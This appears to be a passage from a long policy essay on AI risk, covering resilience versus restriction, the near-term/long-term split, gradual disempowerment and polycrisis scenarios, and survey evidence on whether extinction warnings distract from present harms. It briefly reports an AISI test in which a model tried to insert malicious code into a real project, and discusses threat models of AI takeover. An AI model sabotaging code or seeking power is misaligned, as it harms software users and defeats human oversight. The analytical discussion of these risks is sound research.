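Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting a company that is winning the race decide its speed. That objection supports a law that the companies don't control, which is roughly what Amodei now proposes. Such a law will be hard to pass. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

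### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, reject the assumption behind most of these plans. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because businesses and institutions adopt new methods much more slowly than laboratories invent them. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

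Their alternative is *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A model often can't tell whether a request is malicious, because the same email could be marketing or fraud. They would therefore put more of the defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters, secure software and public-health systems. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do.

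Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI could make things worse. If only a few companies may build powerful models, a single failure or theft could have enormous consequences, and fewer outsiders can study the technology or build defences with it. Restrictions would also be hard to enforce as the cost of building a given model falls. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, restrictions would have concentrated power while adding little safety.

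The evidence from 2026 supports part of this argument. In AISI's test, an attentive maintainer stopped the malicious code, and in Hong and colleagues' trial, a lack of laboratory skills remained an obstacle even with AI advice. Both results suggest defences outside the model still matter. METR's redactions also show how little the public can learn when a few companies hold most of the evidence.

Other findings fit the essay less well. AISI itself warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection against a model that causes trouble inside a laboratory, where researchers use it first. METR's estimate suggests that AI companies quickly adopt their own products for research, even if the rest of the economy is slow.

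The disagreement depends largely on whether dangerous abilities will first cause failures small enough to survive. If they do, societies can patch software and change the rules after each failure, as they have with cars and aircraft. If abilities advance quickly inside a company, the first serious failure could be too large for that approach. The 2026 evidence doesn't rule out either possibility. Every failure so far has been survivable, but that would be true in both cases until a catastrophe happened.

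The practical dispute is narrower than the theoretical one. Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, and incident reports and outside access to models would help. Resilience measures such as better hospitals and more secure software would be worth paying for even if fears of a catastrophe proved groundless. The hard choice is whether to let officials block or delay a model. That power could entrench today's leading companies, and officials could abuse it, but resilience cannot replace it if a system is already beyond control. The present evidence justifies compulsory testing and reporting of near misses. It supports a narrow power to stop a model that fails a published test more strongly than it supports a broad licensing system.

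## Is the line between near-term and long-term harms a sound one?

People who write about AI often call hallucination, bias, copyright, job displacement and surveillance near-term harms, and existential risk a long-term one. These labels fit badly in 2026. An existing model already tried to insert malicious code into a real project in AISI's test, and the face records that US immigration agents collect with Mobile Fortify will last for 15 years.

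### Four scales behind two words

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers had defined the two terms inconsistently. One guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is, so a problem could easily be both. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest using four continuous scales instead. The table applies them to surveillance, usually considered near-term, and to loss of control, usually considered long-term.

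| Scale | Surveillance | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced does the AI have to be? | Today's systems are enough | Beyond today's, though current models already show some early steps |
| Impacts: when do the effects arrive? | Now, and some could last for decades | Not yet, but possibly within years |
| Certainty: how well do people understand the problem? | Well for scans and arrests, poorly for long-run effects on protest and politics | Poorly |
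| Extremity: how large is the harm? | From one wrongful arrest to a government nobody can remove | Human extinction, at worst |

Surveillance is at the near end of the first scale but spread widely across the other three. Calling it near-term hides the possibility that people will get used to being watched and stop objecting. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise a similar worry that current algorithms could entrench inequality irreversibly.

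They list how long consequences last among the things that the old terms confuse. But their "impacts" scale still combines this with when the consequences begin, even though a harm that starts tomorrow could continue indefinitely.

The old terms have also led people to argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on when superhuman AI would arrive. The underlying disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, shared Etzioni's doubt that they could, and compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

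### What the split costs researchers

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) describes two seemingly separate groups of researchers, one studying present harms and the other distant risks, and calls the division a mistake. Those who study distant risks need to follow current work because today's policies and research directions could shape what happens later. Those who study present harms could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans. In a more recent example, Karvonen and Marks reduced racial bias in hiring by altering a model's internal signals, and researchers who worry about loss of control study the same kind of signals to detect deception.

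The split also affects which experts politicians consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. In practice, they say, many researchers treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal and reserve "safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems. They want people to judge each project on its merits instead. That is a good rule for a conference or a research fund, but it does not require one law for all six problems.

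Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend assessing particular risks separately from the politics of risk. Someone can distrust a company's motives for warning about extinction and still ask whether the warning is correct.

### From smaller crises to collapse

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the line between near-term and long-term harms fails because ordinary harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, even if no superintelligent machine ever seized power.

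The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view. A famous example is Bostrom's imaginary system that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more. Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk with *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

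Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake recordings are so common that people no longer know what to believe, and mass surveillance has destroyed much of their trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Earlier disinformation makes it harder for people to cooperate, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

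The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's argument is from collapse to permanent collapse. Earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That shows how fast a shock can spread, but not that recovery would be impossible. It is also hard to tell how much the earlier harms contribute to the collapse in her story, because its trigger, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, would be a disaster even in a healthy society.

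Her distinction is still useful for choosing institutions. For decisive risks, she proposes central control of the most advanced AI, somewhat like the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants regulators in different sectors to share warnings, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses that could bring down several banks at once. A laboratory that tests one model at a time would probably miss accumulative risks.

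### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route with no blackout or other trigger. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

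In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. A café sells coffee because people who earn wages want to buy it. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't completely ignore them. If AI did most of the work people are now paid to do, and did it more cheaply, people would earn less and matter less as customers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters.

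Each change would make the next harder to resist. Companies that had replaced their workers could spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not, and countries would face similar pressure. People might also rely on AI for news, advice and companionship, which could make it harder for them to organise.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably, perhaps on a state income, but have hardly any say in what the economy produces or where society is going. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many can't afford necessities. Either outcome could happen without any system disobeying its owner, so making each model follow instructions would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that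 "no one has a concrete plausible plan" to stop the process.

The argument is weakest for the period when people are losing influence but still have votes, property and the power to strike. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both this account and Kasirzadeh's for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for treating people almost as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers' strike. The European Union, China and the United States also have such different institutions that a single global outcome looks unlikely.

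History only partly supports this objection. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and resistance may delay a change without preventing it. Oil-rich countries, whose governments depend less on taxing workers, are another imperfect comparison. Several Gulf monarchies give citizens little political power, which fits the argument. Norway has stayed democratic, although it already had strong institutions when it found oil. This suggests that it is dangerous when governments stop needing workers' taxes, but that the result is not always the same.

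Chin describes a shorter version of this route, in which people lose their jobs and then can't pay for basic needs. Much of the remedy would then come after AI is in use, by making sure people have an income. Generous benefits could prevent absolute disempowerment but would do little about relative disempowerment. People who depend on payments from a government that no longer needs them might have trouble defending those payments.

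### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) focuses on how harms interact. A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. To keep the argument separate from the usual AI takeover stories, he starts with a world where many governments and companies share power, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions.

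He argues that AI causes several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and greater inequality, and that these harms make each other worse by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality cause unrest. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people can protect themselves, so they have less reason to press for a solution, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on one.

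Third, the combined harm becomes an existential catastrophe. A few people or states might gain so much power that nobody could remove them. Competition might lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until nobody was in control. A weakened society would also be easier for a power-seeking AI system to take over, so the supposedly long-term danger could grow out of the near-term ones.

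Bales calls the third part speculative and claims only that it deserves investigation. Suppose, for illustration, that the first part has a 90% chance of being true, the second a 60% chance if the first is true, and the third a 2% chance if both are. The chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.02, or about 1.1%. Proving the first part beyond doubt, by showing that AI causes several ordinary harms, would raise that chance only to 1.2%, while doubling the estimate for the third part would double it. More evidence about biased hiring or false citations therefore does little to settle whether a polycrisis would be permanent.

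He also concentrates on interactions that make things worse, because he wants to describe how AI could go badly wrong. He notes that interactions can help too. For instance, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

### Does this stretch "existential" too far?

All three accounts use the broad definition of existential risk, which does not require extinction. Under it, people could be richer than today and still have suffered an existential catastrophe, because they could no longer choose their own future. Bales would also count indefinite control of the world by a few superpowers or monopolies, since it would probably rule out a much better future. A critic can fairly object that "existential" sounds grave because it makes people think of everyone dying, and that these writers are applying it to a lasting disappointment.

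Ord insists on a single decisive event, which would exclude the slow routes by definition. That seems too strict, because a gradual loss can be just as permanent as a sudden one. Kasirzadeh compares gradual loss with climate change, where each emission is small but the total effect may be irreversible.

The better objection is that none of the three accounts shows that the loss would be permanent. Slavery and hereditary monarchy lasted for centuries in many countries, and people still ended them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that past systems depended on human labour, which left people some influence and caused systems that failed to meet basic needs to collapse eventually. AI might end that dependence. This is a serious reason to think the future could differ from the past, but the claim is very hard to test because nobody has seen a society that doesn't depend on human labour.

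These can reasonably be called possible routes to an existential catastrophe, but calling the harms along the way existential would be misleading. A clerk who loses her job to software needs an income and perhaps a new occupation, whether or not her dismissal is an early step towards human disempowerment.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The Delphi survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) gives some idea of how experts compare familiar and speculative risks over the same few years. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and asked about harm up to late 2030 across the 24 subdomains of MIT's taxonomy. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed every round.

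Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each estimate comes from 34 to 163 people. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world where governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | After practical measures |
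|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% |

Experts rated false information, usually considered a near-term harm, almost as severe on average as dangerous capabilities (3.44 and 3.49 out of 5). The two differ more in their chance of catastrophe. Unemployment and inequality, another familiar problem, was one of only five risks that stayed above 10% after practical measures. These answers don't fit easily into a division between small present harms and enormous future ones.

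The figures are easy to misunderstand, however, because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. If two million workers each lost $10,000 a year for five years, together they would lose $100 billion without anyone dying. An expert who expected that and an expert who expected a pandemic could both give a high figure.

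None of these figures is a probability of extinction. Earlier forecasting tournaments set the bar for catastrophe as high as 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi figures are averages of what experts believe, not measured frequencies. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects only the uncertainty in that average, not how accurate the experts are.

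The figures may be too high. Some participants volunteered, and volunteers for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records did. But the survey might understate slow social changes, because experts may find it easier to imagine a cyberattack crossing the threshold than a gradual loss of influence.

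MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. It adds that such a chance would be intolerable under most established systems of risk management. That is reasonable if the outcome is a million deaths, but less obviously so if it is $100 billion of losses, which is less than a thousandth of annual world output. The researchers accept that slightly different thresholds could move some risks across the 10% line. The 18 figures also can't be added together, because the same disaster could count under several risks.

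### What shorter timelines leave of the line

The division between near-term and long-term harms made more sense when most people expected advanced AI to be decades away. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. But when the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Because two similar-sounding questions produced dates almost 70 years apart, no single date deserves much confidence.

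Those answers also predate the faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026. Several heads of AI companies now expect human-level systems within a few years. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but they also see models before the public does. On the shortest of these forecasts, this "long-term" technology could arrive before December 2027, when the EU's postponed rules for hiring software, a source of "near-term" harm, are due to apply.

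Prunkl and Whittlestone complained in 2020 that researchers were neglecting the effects of AI five to ten years ahead. That medium term, 2025 to 2030, is also the period the Delphi experts were asked about. It has now begun, and it includes both unreliable chatbots and models that can attack real computer networks.

The line between near-term and long-term harms still has one practical use, as a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. Researchers can count false citations or compare how job applicants are treated, but for loss of control they must reason from tests and precursors. Stating how good the evidence is would be clearer than using the line to imply it. Dates matter for planning, since a government needs to know whether it has two years or twenty to build a testing agency. They do not show which harm deserves more effort.

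### Severity and reversibility

Severity would separate a wasted afternoon from a million deaths, but it is an imperfect replacement for the line between near-term and long-term harms. Each of the six problems covers a wide range of harm, and the Delphi researchers found no easy way to compare deaths with lost money or damaged democracy. Severity is also a poor guide to timing, because a deep recession can hurt millions of people and still end, while a much smaller loss may be permanent.

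Reversibility is a better guide to whether courts can wait for a complaint or the law has to act beforehand.

| Problem | Can people undo the usual harm? | What could make it permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Usually, with a correction or compensation | Someone dies after following false advice |
| Bias | Partly, since money rarely restores a missed career | Years of biased decisions shape who gets education, work and wealth |
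| Copyright | Mostly, with payment | Thousands of people download a model that contains the work |
| Displacement | Partly, and less easily for older workers | People lose the bargaining power they need to recover |
| Surveillance | Partly, since cameras can come down but copied data may survive | A government uses it to prevent any effective opposition |
| Existential risk | No | It is permanent by definition |

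Reversibility should not be the only test, because many small harms are also permanent. A reader can't recover ten minutes lost to a false answer, but that loss hardly justifies licensing chatbots. A severity test is needed to exclude such cases. Together, the two tests separate a false citation from a fatal medical error, though both are hallucinations, and a deleted face scan from a permanent police state, though both involve surveillance. The label "near-term" would cover all of these except possibly the police state.

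Neither test can remove the uncertainty about slow changes. A country may not know that a change has become irreversible until it tries to reverse it and fails. For job displacement and surveillance, governments therefore need to watch whether people still have the means to reverse course, such as savings, independent courts and elections that can remove a government. It is easier to observe these than to predict when AI will surpass humans.

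## Do warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms?

In June 2023, the month after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public risk assessment, disputes the editorial, but the concern was widespread. A British House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

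The claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms is known as the distraction argument. Researchers can test it by checking whether attention to present harms falls when extinction is in the news, without first agreeing on how likely extinction is.

### The argument and its mirror image

Attention, money and legislative time are limited. A Senate committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on hiring software, and a foundation can give away each dollar only once. A focus on extinction may also suit AI companies, because nobody can sue over a system that doesn't exist yet, while a rejected job applicant or a novelist can sue over one that does. An executive who warns of catastrophe looks responsible, and lawmakers may ask for that executive's help in writing the rules. The people harmed by today's systems, who often have little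 political influence, have to wait. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this "deferred justice" in its summary of the argument.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the argument into premises. Talk of extinction supposedly increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist. If it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. They find most of this unsupported. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing dangers down. (Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction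 risk.)

Some people who fear extinction complain, conversely, that work on bias or copyright uses up talent and political energy. They also say that a law against one visible fault lets politicians claim to have dealt with AI while developers go on building more powerful systems. Some add that US officials came to associate the word "safety" with rules on bias and misinformation, and so stopped listening to warnings about catastrophe.

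The total amount of concern about AI may be able to grow, although both complaints are based on the assumption that it is fixed. Someone who reads that AI could end humanity might also start to worry about what it will do to her job.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test of whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*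 so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures. *Capability* was how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. *Likelihood* was the chance that it would happen within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

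| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
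| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but not less capable of causing present harms. In the first study, belief in both rose. The only result that suggests distraction is a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. That result did not replicate in the third study, which was larger.

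Participants in the third study also worried more about present harms on two of the three measures. They thought AI was more capable of causing these harms than of causing an existential disaster, and that the harms were more likely to happen. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because a threat to human survival would be much worse. Perhaps they were rating how real each outcome felt. The title of the University of Zurich's press release for the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, therefore slightly overstates the findings.

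Like the AP-NORC poll on government priorities, the experiments let people rate everything highly, so they may miss a trade-off that would appear if people had only one vote or donation to give. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings and asked about petitions and policies, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is little exposure compared with years of news coverage. The reported effects are only those of extinction warnings on concern about present harms, so they don't show whether reading about bias makes people care less about extinction.

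More importantly, survey participants don't set research budgets or committee timetables. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about chatbots, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether extinction warnings divert funding or regulators' attention. Arvind Narayanan of *AI Snake Oil* went further after the study appeared, saying publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and saw no sign of the effect among advocacy groups either. He gave the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had benefited both those focused on extinction and those focused on present harms.

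### Which warnings move people

Warnings about extinction would need to hold people's attention well to crowd out other subjects, and a message test suggests that they don't. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

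The survey used *maximum difference scaling*. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and wording matters: a single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health average. Respondents reported only what would persuade them, and nobody checked whether they took any action. Trippenbach and colleagues campaign for stronger rules against AI risks, including catastrophic ones, but their result is awkward for people who share that aim and have spent years warning the public about extinction.

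Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children first. Public anger over chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and liability rules that would later help against larger dangers. This contradicts the complaint that attention to present harms crowds out preparation for catastrophe. They admit that the strategy might not work, because legislators could stop at a narrow measure such as an age limit for chatbots.

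### Laws, hearings and money

US state legislators have so far spent more effort on present harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 state bills in 2025 and sorted them by subject. Frontier or foundation models accounted for 2.9% and "AI safety" for 5.4%, compared with 9.6% for employment and 11.7% for high-risk automated decisions.

The pattern continued in 2026. States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that chatbots were the most common subject, with close to 100 bills in 34 states. Catastrophic risk remained on the agenda, and IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* names six more states that considered bills on it.

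Reports by state legislative committees are even more lopsided. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 44% of them discussed misinformation and 27% discussed problems such as relying too heavily on AI in decisions, but none addressed AI pursuing its own goals. This gives some support, at least in the states, to the opposite complaint that present harms draw attention away from extinction risks.

However, the number of bills is a limited measure of attention. One bill on frontier models can attract more lobbying than fifty on chatbots, and nobody knows how many laws on bias the states would have passed without news coverage of extinction warnings. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risk. This shows that politicians can deal with both subjects in one session, but one may still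 have taken time from the other.

Distraction from present harms is easier to see when an agenda has room for only a few topics. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. This was a real choice of priorities within one institution, but fear of extinction was probably not the only reason for it, since the new remit stressed crime and national security.

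*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, where ten of the 16 participants came from industry. It argues that sweeping promises about AI's future benefits were the main distraction from present harms at the hearings. Critics are right that companies can talk about the future to avoid questions about the present, but they can do this as easily by promising benefits as by warning of extinction.

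The evidence on company motives is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive signed the statement on extinction, yet the company opposed early state bills on frontier models. It would have had less reason to oppose them if such warnings led only to rules that suited it. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, reports that OpenAI later endorsed a similar bill in Illinois as a way for a few large states to set a standard for the whole country, an endorsement that fits the critics' account better.

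The effect on funding is the hardest to judge. The Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), far more than most groups working on bias could expect to raise. But its donor might never have paid for research on hiring software. Funding for present harms also grew after warnings about extinction made headlines. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. Ten American foundations then promised more than $200 million for similar work. The warnings may have contributed to this growth, or ChatGPT may have made every AI cause easier to fund.

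### Two research fields that seldom meet

Researchers who study AI's dangers are divided. Those in *AI ethics* mostly study fairness, accountability and harm to particular groups, while those in *AI safety* mostly study whether advanced systems will behave as intended. If the two groups compete for the same money and attention, each has a reason to see the other as a distraction.

Roytburg and Miller measured the division between AI safety and AI ethics researchers by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove papers that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442. They classified papers with only safety terms as safety, papers with only ethics terms as ethics, and the rest as mixed. They found that 83.1% of collaborations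 were within one camp. If researchers in two equally large camps chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about half.

The keywords are a rough guide. "Explainability" counts as a safety term, although many ethics researchers study it. How the study treats mixed authors matters more. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own camp. These two figures produce exactly 83.1% if every collaboration is either within a camp or across the two. The calculation therefore seems either to assign each mixed author to a side or to leave them out, which would exclude the people most likely to connect the fields.

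Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked instead at how ethics and safety papers discuss each other's field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on *engagement*, meaning how seriously it discusses the other field's positions, and on *integration*, meaning how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes. The figures leave out 19 papers with no full text online.

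| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: ignoring the other field or citing it in passing | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: including both sets of concerns without discussing the disagreement | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging: facing the disagreement and working on a shared problem | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: trying to discredit the other field | High | Low | 32 |

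Confrontation was more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). Safety papers more often practised coexistence or bridging.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could score thousands of papers because they used a language model as the judge, but the human check on its scores was weak. They scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures partly reflect the model's influence on their scores. Even so, the main result would hold if the model had made many errors. If it had identified only a third of the papers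 that belong in the three rarer modes, about 86% would still count as disengaged.

The meaning of that number is less certain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from irrelevance. An engineer who writes about protecting image classifiers from tampering may have no reason to mention hiring bias. Separation between the two fields also doesn't show that one draws attention away from the other. Roytburg and Miller's collection contains almost equal numbers of pure ethics and pure safety papers (2,959 and 2,874), so safety research has hardly displaced ethics research at these conferences.

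### The case for shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for joint work on particular problems that both fields already study, but they don't ask the fields to merge or adopt the same values. They argue that researchers working separately may repeat each other's mistakes or miss harms that one field's solution causes in the other's area. For example, some methods that reduce toxic language in models have made the models' predictions more biased against marginalised groups, which a safety team that measured only toxicity would miss.

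Their most promising candidate is the question of what tests of AI systems can establish. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks don't define what they measure, and safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect truthfulness may instead detect whether a sentence contains the word "not". Other candidates include the release of open models, failures involving several AI systems, and public oversight of companies racing one another.

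Joint work can also blur real disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation is sometimes useful because it exposes assumptions that polite cooperation would leave unexamined. Their study also leaves out conflicts over money. Two teams may agree about a benchmark's flaws, for example, but still compete for the same grant.

### The untested part of the claim

The evidence suggests that hearing about extinction does not make people care less about present harms, and the bill counts suggest that extinction has not taken over the agenda in US state legislatures. But no study described here tests whether warnings about extinction have shifted budgets, lobbying or officials' time away from present harms. The British examples suggest that this could happen where one institution has to choose between them.

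Researchers could test part of this with existing data. AGORA, the archive behind MIT's governance map, includes most federal AI laws and bills since 2020, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). If warnings about extinction drew attention away from other subjects, coverage of discrimination and privacy should have fallen below its earlier trend after the spring of 2023. ChatGPT had appeared only a few months before, so its effect would be hard to separate from that of the warnings. Testing the claim about companies would require lobbying records, to compare a firm's public statements about extinction with its requests to legislators on liability, hiring and copyright in the same months.

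## Where do the problems collide or overlap, and should one law cover them all?

A government could not tackle all six problems at full strength, even with unlimited money and attention, because some remedies work against one another. This problem, which Guha and colleagues call "value conflict," arises both between laws and inside companies.

### Watching chats to prevent attacks

Developers scan conversations for signs that a user is planning violence or building a weapon. In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring flagged violent content from a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company banned the account but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people, and OpenAI then said it would refer more such cases to the police.

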